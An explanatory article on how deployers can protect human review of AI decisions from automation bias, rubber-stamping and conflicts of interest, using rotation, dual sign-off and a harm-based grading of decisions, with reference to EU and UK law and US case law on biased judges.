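# Conflict-of-interest rules, rotation and dual sign-off in human review of AI decisions

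## What human review of AI decisions is for and how it fails

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks what an AI system decides or recommends about someone and has the power to change it. Benefit offices, banks, employers, hospitals and police forces use it. The organisation that runs the system, called the deployer, appoints a reviewer. The system's output stands unless the reviewer changes it, which is called an override. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require a reviewer where a decision can do serious harm.

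Conflict-of-interest rules, rotation and dual sign-off are ways to protect that review. A conflict-of-interest rule keeps a reviewer from having a stake in a case's outcome. Rotation changes the reviewer, the pairing of reviewers or the task after a set time or number of cases. Under dual sign-off, also called the four-eyes principle, a decision takes effect only if two people approve it. All three are older than AI, and auditors and banks have long relied on them.

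The main purpose of human review is to reduce harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. Deployers and lawmakers often hope for more, such as a reviewer noticing unusual cases that the system handles badly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out the irony that organisations often adopt an AI system because people did the task imperfectly, then appoint those same people to catch the system's mistakes.

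### One refused claim, from output to effect

Unemployment insurance in the United States shows where a person can step in. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a claim is ordinarily handled. A worker explains why and how the job ended. The agency notifies the employer, who may dispute the account. An adjudicator then decides whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and whether the job ended through no fault of their own. If the two accounts differ, the adjudicator questions one or both sides, which can take weeks.

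In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues tested an AI system that drafts those questions. Suppose instead that a state installs one that recommends the outcome. This is plausible. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes states using AI for some of the extra work that stricter eligibility checks will create, and warns that a small discrepancy, such as slightly different income figures on two applications, can cut off an eligible person's benefits.

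A claimant has quit a warehouse job and mentions in passing that the shifts were short-staffed and unsafe. Her employer's form says she left without a reason. The system recommends refusing her claim, but the recommendation has no effect unless the adjudicator, who is now the reviewer, approves it. The adjudicator can ask what she meant by "unsafe", find that her reason meets the legal test, and override the recommendation. If the adjudicator approves it, she goes without the money, and the refusal becomes an adverse decision, meaning one that harms the person it concerns. She can still appeal to an administrative law judge. Quality teams also check a random sample of decisions each quarter, which may include hers.

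The legal scholar Johann Laux separates these positions by their influence on the outcome. The adjudicator exercises first-degree oversight, because that person could have made the decision come out differently. The judge and the quality teams exercise second-degree oversight, because they can only correct a decision that already exists. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions described both to Big Issue, saying that a caseworker always makes the award decision and that anyone who disagrees can appeal. According to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*, the department has used an AI tool on more than 780,000 claims for Employment and Support Allowance since July 2020. The department insists that its staff do not simply accept the result, but only a test of the reviewers could confirm this.

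Only first-degree review can prevent harm to the claimant entirely. An appeal begins only if the claimant files one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sample audits take place after the fact and that errors in files outside the sample may never be found. Second-degree reviewers have one advantage, however, because they can compare many files. A fraud-detection model that Michigan introduced in 2013 led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. An adjudicator reviewing a single file has little chance of recognising a fault on that scale.

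Human reviewers also make mistakes, so they can introduce errors as well as correct them. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of refusals of food assistance are wrong, and they describe a "benefits roulette" in which the result may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts.

### Automation bias

The adjudicator in the example sees the word "refuse" on the screen before reading the file. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even against other evidence. People use the output in place of a search they would otherwise have made. Sterz and colleagues describe a related effect, anchoring, in which a person who has seen a score notices mainly the facts that agree with it. With a refusal on the screen, the employer's form looks decisive and a stray remark about safety is easy to miss.

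The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The system was simulated and wrong suggestions were frequent, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a working clinic.

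General training in AI does not seem to be enough either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI-literacy training, worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work.

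Human review may work worst on hard cases, where a deployer most needs a second opinion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which a model had low confidence. When people saw the model's two leading answers, they did much better on the 46 items the model had got right, but not meaningfully better on the 76 it had got wrong.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against parties who never responded, reviewers relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine that found it used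 online workers with no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The survey suggests that much of the bias may come from participants who had no incentive to review properly. The mammogram readers don't fit that explanation well, since they were specialists doing their own kind of work, although in a simulation. Still, if incentives account for even part of the bias, the deployer can influence it through the workload and rewards it sets for reviewers.

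The EU's AI Act explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that many causes of this bias lie in the reviewer's organisation, which the provider does not run.

### Reviewers who do not look and reviewers who serve someone else

Perfunctory review, or rubber-stamping, is approval without examination. Sometimes reviewers have too much work to do anything else. In an example from *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a person must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. That is 10,000 pages, or about 21 a minute over an eight-hour day without breaks or other duties. Even a well-trained, honest reviewer who is free to override decisions could not examine the reports at that rate.

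Reviewers can fail in this way even when their workload is manageable. When a system has been right for months, it is rational for the reviewer to focus on something else, and if nothing bad follows, this becomes a habit. Sterz and colleagues use an existing term for this, "learned carelessness".

In captured review, the reviewer examines the decision, perhaps closely, but decides in the interest of the deployer, the vendor or another party. This can happen without a bribe or an order. The European Commission ran an experiment in which some 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions, many of them with AI recommendations. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that in the interviews and workshops that followed, professionals often put company interests ahead of fairness.

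Managers can also openly pressure reviewers not to override an algorithm. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help each received. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

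These failures can be impossible to tell apart in the records, because each leaves a name, a date and an approval. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure could come from officers who never checked the recommendation, who checked but were afraid to disagree, or who checked and rightly agreed, so an acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of whether review is working.

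If the deployer cuts a rubber-stamping reviewer's load from a hundred cases a day to ten, the reviewer will probably begin to catch some errors, but the same change would give a captured reviewer more time to justify the same result. A captured reviewer can also override the system often, always in one direction. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist reviewer of university admissions who overturns the system's output whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

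Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, combined a conflict of interest with a failure to review. Its software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and staff were formally responsible for validating the resulting debt notices. But the agency's performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, which led many employees to process them without proper review. More staff under the same targets might only have sent out more notices.

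### Four conditions for effective review

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person's oversight is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A failure of oversight can therefore be traced to whichever of these the person lacks.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. The adjudicator has it if the agency's case system accepts an override before the refusal goes out. The AEPD's counterexample is a prison officer who sees an algorithm's prediction that an inmate will reoffend but can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision based on it. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it. A reviewer who reads 21 pages a minute cannot gain that knowledge. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through.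 Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which in the benefit case means wanting to prevent wrongful refusals while giving other legitimate interests their due.

In Sterz and colleagues' account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. They therefore consider human review effective when the reviewer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. These conditions all come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

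A conflict of interest is a personal or organisational stake that gives a reviewer a reason to favour one outcome whatever the merits of the case. It undermines fitting intentions, but the other conditions for effective review can still be met. For example, adjudicators whose bonus depends on how many files they close may know how to override the system, have the claimant's remark about safety in front of them, and be fully alert. They are fully responsible for the wrongful refusal, but their review is still ineffective. Better explanations from the system or a clearer screen would not solve the problem, because these reviewers do not lack information.

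A reviewer's conflict of interest need not be financial. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must guard against unfairness in an AI-assisted hiring process and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Requiring a report after every override sounds like good accountability, but reviewers may let a bad output stand if they doubt they can explain their reasons. The AEPD identifies two other pressures on reviewers, the money an organisation has already spent on a system and limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute.

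The conditions are not always easy to tell apart. Sterz and colleagues accept that learned carelessness may be a loss of self-control or a drift in intentions, and a deployer who mistakes one for the other will choose the wrong remedy.

### What each safeguard acts on

Conflict-of-interest rules address a reviewer's motives. They aim to ensure that the reviewer gains nothing by agreeing with the system and loses nothing by overriding it. They don't help when the problem is workload, such as having 10,000 pages to read by evening.

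Rotation is meant to counter familiarity and habit. A reviewer who has dealt with the same vendor for years may come to see cases as the vendor does, and one who has seen thousands of correct outputs may have stopped checking. The EDPS presents rotation mainly as a way to protect impartiality, and gives auditors and review panels as examples. The drawback is that a new reviewer knows the system less well than the one they replace.

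A second reviewer guards against one person's slips, prejudice or misconduct, because a bad decision then goes through only if the second reviewer colludes or isn't paying attention. This protection depends on the two people failing on different cases. Two adjudicators who work to the same quota and see the same AI recommendation may well approve the same wrongful refusal.

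## Deciding which decisions need an independent or a second reviewer

A deployer choosing between one reviewer and two assumes that people can oversee AI decisions effectively. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that they mostly cannot. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. The policymakers behind them rarely cite evidence that such review works.

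### Review as cover for a bad system

Green argues that restricting fully automated decisions achieves little, because an agency can escape the rule by adding a person who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion does not reliably help either. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining a system's output can make matters worse, because people may trust a wrong output more when it comes with reasons. Green reports one encouraging case, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

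Green also objects that the promise of review makes a poor system acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed its users, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies had put the system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

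Courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

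The claim that people cannot review AI decisions effectively is the weaker of the two, because it generalises from mixed evidence, such as the studies of automation bias in the previous section. Whether review works seems to depend on the task, so a deployer has to find out whether it works for its own. The claim about legitimacy is harder to answer because, as Green points out, even perfect review would not make an unjust use of AI just, and would make it harder for critics to argue that the agency should stop. Rotation and second signatures carry the same risk, since they make a review look more trustworthy whether or not the system should be in use.

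### Justifying the system and testing the review

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it, starting with a public report on whether the decision should involve the algorithm at all. He would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate they became. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, it must have passed open and rigorous tests for that task, with stricter standards where errors do more harm.

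If a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the work, and too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. In the mixed cases, Green's default is that people decide without the algorithm unless tests show that it improves their decisions. The warehouse worker's claim from the previous section is a mixed case even if the system is good, because somebody has to judge whether short-staffed, unsafe shifts were reason enough to quit, and no fixed rule settles that.

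If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can oversee it. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then running experiments with the officials who will do the work, and monitoring the system after launch, for example to check whether overrides differ by race. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public meeting and the council's approval.

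The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, similarly advises EU institutions not to put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. This advice is in some tension with the regulators' guidance that Green quotes, under which a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the system may not count as a reviewer. A high override rate can mean that reviewers are paying attention or that the system is bad. If the rate stays high, the deployer should repair the system before hiring more reviewers.

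Green's tests have a gap that matters for conflicts of interest. A laboratory experiment can show whether people are able to find errors, but usually not whether they would act on them under a manager who judges them by how many files they close, because the experiment includes no such manager. An agency could pass Green's first stage with capable reviewers and then set targets that discourage them from acting on the errors they find.

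### Laux's answer: build distrust into the institution

Johann Laux accepts Green's call for testing and also raises the problem of reviewers' motives. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its elections, courts and separation of powers are designed on the assumption that officials may go wrong. Laux would build some of the same distrust into the oversight of AI reviewers and auditors, and he condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six.

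Under the principle of justification, an institution must show that its use of AI is sound and its overseers are competent, with tests that also cover the overseers' incentives. Periodical mandates limit how long an overseer serves. Laux applies this to outside auditors, who may go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again. Collective decisions spread power over several people, as in a jury, in case one of them has bad motives. Limited competence of institutions means that no overseer has unchecked power, and Laux suggests that equally expert bodies watch each other.

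The last two principles concern people outside the review process. The principle of justiciability and accountability lets people contest or appeal a decision and perhaps hold a negligent overseer liable. Transparency lets the public see whether a human really took part, how the review works and how well reviewers did in tests.

Laux expects these principles to improve overseers' motives more than their skill. Periodical mandates may reduce an overseer's competence, and collective decisions may or may not improve it, because groups sometimes amplify their members' mistakes. If reviewers miss errors because they don't understand the system, a deployer that rotates them may make things worse.

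He also sees a limit to Green's demand for proof. Deaths and injuries are easy to count, but to show that reviewers protect a right such as fairness, people must first agree on what a fair result is. Benefit offices can use appeal judges' decisions as a partial standard, although these cover only the claimants who appeal.

Laux argues for the six principles from political theory, writing mainly for public bodies, and does not test them. The principles make a reviewer less likely to serve the wrong interest, but they do not fully answer Green, because a review with these safeguards can still lend respectability to a system that nobody should use. Green's question of whether to use the system at all therefore has to come first, and Laux's principles help in designing the review if the answer is yes.

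### What the law requires and what regulators advise

Lawmakers have adopted little of this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human review takes a decision out of this rule only if the review is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The table compares these texts with newer ones.

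| Text | Status in December 2026 | Independence of the reviewer | Second person | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | No express rule | No | No |
| EU authorities' guidelines on Article 22 | Advice | Authority and competence to change the decision, but no conflict-of-interest rule | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding law, but the duties do not apply yet | Competence, training, authority and support, but no conflict-of-interest rule | Only for remote biometric identification | No |
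| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | Binding since 5 February 2026 | No express rule | No | No |
| ICO draft guidance, chapters on the law and the safeguards | Draft advice | Discretion and authority to change the decision, but no conflict-of-interest rule | No | No |
| EDPS checklist | Advice to EU institutions | Reviewers work independently of each other, but no conflict-of-interest item | Yes, for decisions with legal effects or a high impact | Yes, across tasks |

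The AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Other high-risk systems follow in 2028. The postponement covers Articles 14 and 26, so a deployer preparing a review today has about a year before those duties apply. The GDPR already applies to the same decisions if they involve personal data.

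### Does the AI Act forbid a reviewer with a stake?

Article 26 will require deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Article 14 requires providers to build systems so that these people can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret an output, override it and stop the system. Neither article mentions a reviewer's interests. A bank could assign the review of loan refusals to someone whose bonus depends on refusing risky customers and still meet every express requirement, as long as that person had the skill and power to override the system.

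The AI Act bars notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some high-risk systems, from activities that could compromise their independent judgement. Since the Act has this conflict-of-interest rule for certifiers, the lack of one for reviewers is unlikely to be an oversight. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. The EU's directive on platform work, unlike the AI Act, protects reviewers from dismissal for doing their job.

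The Act requires deployers to use capable and empowered reviewers, but it does not expressly bar reviewers with a stake in the result. A court could still infer a duty to avoid conflicts of interest from Article 14, which requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", because a reviewer who gains from one outcome may not do so. It could also infer this duty from the word "authority" if managers punish every override. Public bodies may also have to follow national rules on the impartiality of officials.

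### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the new Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If the decision is also significant, the deployer must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and have a human review it. A deployer whose reviewers only rubber-stamp significant decisions therefore owes all of these safeguards, and may be breaking the law without knowing it. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) describes research by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, which found that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making solely automated decisions, and that some did not realise it.

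The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, sets out what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision when the assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system, and take the relevant data into account. The review must come before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

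Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator's guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. The list of what a reviewer should be able to do is therefore advice on how to meet the law. The list includes little about motive, so the adjudicators from the previous section, whose bonus depends on closing files, could meet every item on it.

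People who ask for a human review after a solely automated decision get no stronger assurance. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends a qualified reviewer with access to all the data and to any new evidence from the person affected. The chapter doesn't bar the manager who bought the system from doing the review. It advises deployers to analyse the outcomes of these reviews, because the system may have a fault if reviewers regularly change its decisions.

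The guidance on automated decisions is still a draft. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, describes the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code should follow in 2027. Arnold & Porter expect that courts will have to take the code into account, which would give the regulator's views on meaningful review more weight than they have now.

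### The strictest advice

Only the EDPS recommends both a second reviewer and rotation. In its checklist, the EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee any decision with legal effects or a high impact, such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds. It also recommends a documented way to break ties and a record of how often reviewers agree. It says operators should rotate across tasks to avoid becoming habituated, and should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS presents these recommendations as a self-assessment, which an institution cannot use to prove compliance.

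Other European authorities, including Spain's AEPD and the Dutch data protection authority, have focused on the single reviewer. The Dutch authority consulted in 2025 on advice about making human intervention meaningful.

The EDPS threshold is difficult to apply in a large office. Every refusal of a benefit has a legal effect, so every refusal would need two people, even when the claimant can resubmit the form the next day. Without extra staff, each reviewer has half the time per file, and both reviews may become perfunctory. A deployer therefore needs a way to choose which decisions get a second reviewer.

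### A method for grading decisions

A deployer can start by asking how much harm a wrong decision would do and whether anyone could undo it in time. The ICO's list of significant effects is a good guide to severity. It covers effects on a person's money, job, health, education, housing, access to essential services and reputation, and it takes account of people who are especially vulnerable. Reversibility depends on time as well as on law, because a successful appeal may restore a benefit only after the claimant has lost her home.

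Canada has used a similar approach for federal agencies. The 2021 version of its directive, which Green quotes, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high or very high. The table below goes further by assigning a minimum level of protection. "Independent" means the reviewer has no stake in the outcome and does not report on the case to someone who has one.

| Harm from a wrong decision | Easy to reverse in time | Hard to reverse in time |
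|---|---|---|
| Minor | One reviewer without a personal stake, with sample audits | One independent reviewer, and a chance for the person to object before the decision takes effect |
| Serious | One independent reviewer, with a second for the files most likely to hide an error | Two independent reviewers before the decision takes effect |

A frozen bank account may be a nuisance for one customer but leave another unable to pay the rent. If the deployer cannot tell in advance who will suffer serious harm, it should treat everyone as if they might. The ICO gives the same advice for its safeguards.

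How a second reviewer can help depends on how easy the errors are to spot. One attentive person will usually find an error that is plain from the file. If an error can be found only by phoning the claimant, a second person who reads the same file may miss it too, so the deployer should have that person make the call. Two signatures on each file would probably not have exposed a fault like the one in Michigan's fraud model, so the deployer also needs someone who compares many files.

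Volume affects both the total harm and the cost of preventing it. Suppose a system recommends *N* adverse decisions, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the first reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors. Then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrongful decisions get through. If a second reviewer catches a share *d* of those, the second review prevents *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *d* wrongful decisions. The share *d* will often be lower than *c* because the remaining errors are the ones the first reviewer found hard. The formula leaves out correct adverse decisions that a reviewer wrongly blocks, which a deployer should count separately.

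A second reviewer should sign off on adverse decisions. Some agencies instead ask for a supervisor's approval of every override, a practice that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. Its drawback is that disagreeing with the system then takes one more person than agreeing with it.

### Three decisions

In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human-resources manager decides whether to issue a warning. The harm is usually minor, and the employer can withdraw the warning. Errors are fairly easy to find, since the manager can compare the log with the shift plan and ask the employee. One reviewer is enough, provided it isn't a supervisor who has been quarrelling with the employee. If a third warning leads to dismissal, the dismissal needs to be graded as a separate decision.

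Refusing the warehouse worker's unemployment claim is more serious. She loses her income. An appeal can restore it, but the money may arrive too late. Whether the decision counts as reversible depends on how quickly the state settles appeals. In a state that settles them within days, every refusal needs an independent reviewer, and some need a second reviewer.

Suppose the system recommends 1,000 refusals a month and 100 are wrong. The first reviewer catches 60 of these, which leaves 940 refusals, 40 of them wrong. If a second reviewer would catch half the remaining errors, reviewing all 940 files would prevent 20 wrongful refusals, or one for every 47 files. Now suppose 300 of the 940 files contain a dispute between worker and employer, and 30 of the 40 errors are among them. Reviewing only those 300 would prevent 15 wrongful refusals, or one for every 20 files. The office could use the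 time saved to call claimants. It would still miss errors in the undisputed files, so it should audit a random sample of them. Where appeals take months, the table requires two reviewers for every refusal, and the office has to find the staff or stop using the recommendations.

A facial recognition match that leads to an arrest belongs in the highest grade. Nobody can undo a night in a cell, and the person may lose their job because of the arrest. Errors are also hard to spot, as the London officers' overconfidence suggests. Such a match needs at least two independent reviewers, and the second needs evidence other than the same pair of photographs, such as where the suspect was at the time.

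Even a second reviewer would not make a system as poor as the one in Detroit reliable. If 96 of every 100 matches are wrong, the first reviewer rejects 90% of the wrong ones, and the second rejects half of the wrong ones that remain, about five wrong matches still get through, along with at most four correct ones.

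## Finding a reviewer's conflicts of interest

Dual sign-off offers no protection if both reviewers gain from a refusal, so a deployer has to find out what each reviewer stands to gain or lose. Courts have dealt with conflicts of interest for centuries under the maxim that no one should judge their own case.

### No one should judge their own cause

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) is the classic American case on a judge's financial conflict of interest. During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try liquor offences from anywhere in their county without a jury. Mayor Pugh of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people near Cincinnati, convicted Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid. The mayor received $12 in costs for the case, which he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. Over about seven months, such fees brought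 him $696.35 on top of his salary.

The Court reversed the conviction without finding that the mayor had acted dishonestly. It accepted that some mayors would not let $12 influence them. Its test was whether the procedure might tempt "the average man as a judge" to convict on weaker evidence than the law requires. A deployer can use this test without knowing what influences a particular reviewer, because it only requires examining how reviewers are paid.

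The mayor also had a stake on the village's behalf, because it kept half of the fines and he looked after its finances. When a majority of voters petitioned against the liquor court, he answered that he would keep it going if the village needed the money. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a stake of this kind is enough by itself to disqualify a judge. Monroeville's mayor took no share of the fines, but his court supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue each year from 1964 to 1968. Monroeville argued that a convicted driver could have the case tried again from scratch in another court. The Court replied that the driver was entitled to an impartial judge the first time, and that nothing suggested the chance of a reversal would weaken the incentive to convict. A deployer that defends a conflicted reviewer by pointing to the appeals process is making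 the same argument as Monroeville. Justice White dissented because he would not presume that mayors would break their oaths, and preferred to decide case by case.

Some financial stakes are too remote to disqualify a decision-maker. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by the mayor of Xenia, whose salary was the same whether he convicted or acquitted. The fines went into the general fund that paid him, but he had little say over the city's finances. A benefit adjudicator who earned five dollars per refusal would be in Mayor Pugh's position. The head of a benefits unit who reviews refusals and must also deliver savings resembles the mayor of Monroeville. An adjudicator on a fixed salary, with no responsibility for the budget, is closer to the mayor of Xenia.

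These rulings concern criminal trials under the US Constitution, so they do not bind a bank that reviews its own loan refusals. *Tumey* also leaves kinship and personal bias mostly to legislatures. A deployer should set a stricter standard, because a stake too small to void a conviction can still bias thousands of routine decisions.

*Tumey* also describes an old English rule that matters for dual sign-off. Two justices could order a pauper's removal from a parish. If one of them lived there, the order was void even though the other had also signed it, because the resident justice was liable for the local tax that supported the poor.

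### Six conflicts to look for

The table gives, for each type of conflict, a question to ask and a sign that the conflict may be present. The deployer should ask the same questions about the reviewer's manager, who can pass a conflict on to the reviewer by giving instructions.

| Conflict | Question | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or targets tied to outcomes | Would the reviewer's pay, ranking or contract change if more cases went one way? | A bonus formula or league table that counts refusals, debts or closed files |
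| An employer that saves money by refusing | Who keeps the money after a refusal, and does the reviewer answer for that budget? | A savings forecast that assumes a certain number of refusals |
| Having built, bought or championed the system | Would frequent overrides embarrass the reviewer? | The reviewer's name on the business case or the purchase contract |
| Having made the first decision | Would an override mean admitting a mistake, or contradicting a superior? | The same person or team on both decisions |
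| Fear of punishment for overriding | What happened to the last person who overrode the system and was wrong? | Overrides need a written reason or approval, but acceptances do not |
| Dependence on the vendor | Could the vendor affect the reviewer's job, next contract or access to information? | The vendor employs or trains the reviewers, or is their only source on the system's errors |

A target can favour one outcome even when its terms apply equally to grants and refusals. Suppose an adjudicator has seven hours a day for reviews. Accepting a recommended refusal takes five minutes, while overriding it takes 25 because the adjudicator has to make a phone call and write an explanation. An adjudicator who accepts every refusal closes 84 files a day, and one who overrides one in ten closes 60. A bonus for closed files therefore pays the adjudicator to agree with the system. To find such a conflict,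 the deployer has to measure how long it takes to accept a recommendation and how long it takes to override one.

An employer's interest in saving money becomes a reviewer's conflict of interest when it shapes the reviewer's instructions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers and tells both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors that decisions should not favour policyholders too often. This gives the assessors a reason other than merit to refuse a claim, even if they earn a flat salary. Because the designers received the same instruction, the algorithm's recommendation is not an independent check on the assessors.

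People who championed a system have their reputation at stake. A manager who promised the board that the system would be accurate has to explain every month of frequent overrides. This conflict is a reason to keep the manager from deciding cases, but they can still give evidence and may be the best person to explain how the system works. Reviewers who made the first decision in a case have a stake only in that case, so they may still review a colleague's files well.

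Fear is harder to find in written records. The EDPS notes that operators may accept an output because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. A reviewer who accepts a wrong output can put some of the blame on the system, while one who wrongly overrides a correct output usually takes all of it. AEPD adds that an override may harm other people as well as the reviewer, so a deployer should also ask whether a team loses out when one member disagrees with the system.

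A reviewer can become dependent on anyone who controls what the reviewer may know or say. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to adjust grades. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, and according to the EDPS, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. A vendor that gives reviewers error data only on similar terms has power over them even if it never pays them.

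### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's experiment with hiring and lending professionals, mentioned earlier, is useful here because it combined decisions made for money with interviews about employers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the design. The team first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay.

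The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict who would work or repay well. One version, which they called generic, used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version used neither.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from the fair system and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers told those with advice how their system treated gender and nationality. Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. They followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Professionals without advice tended to favour women, while those advised by the generic system tended to disfavour women and Italians.

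All the professionals had a financial stake. The researchers paid human resources professionals for each arithmetic problem that an applicant they chose solved correctly, and banking professionals according to how much an applicant repaid. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, yet they often did not follow it, so a financial incentive does not automatically determine a reviewer's decisions. But the experiment cannot show how much the stake mattered, because it had no group without one.

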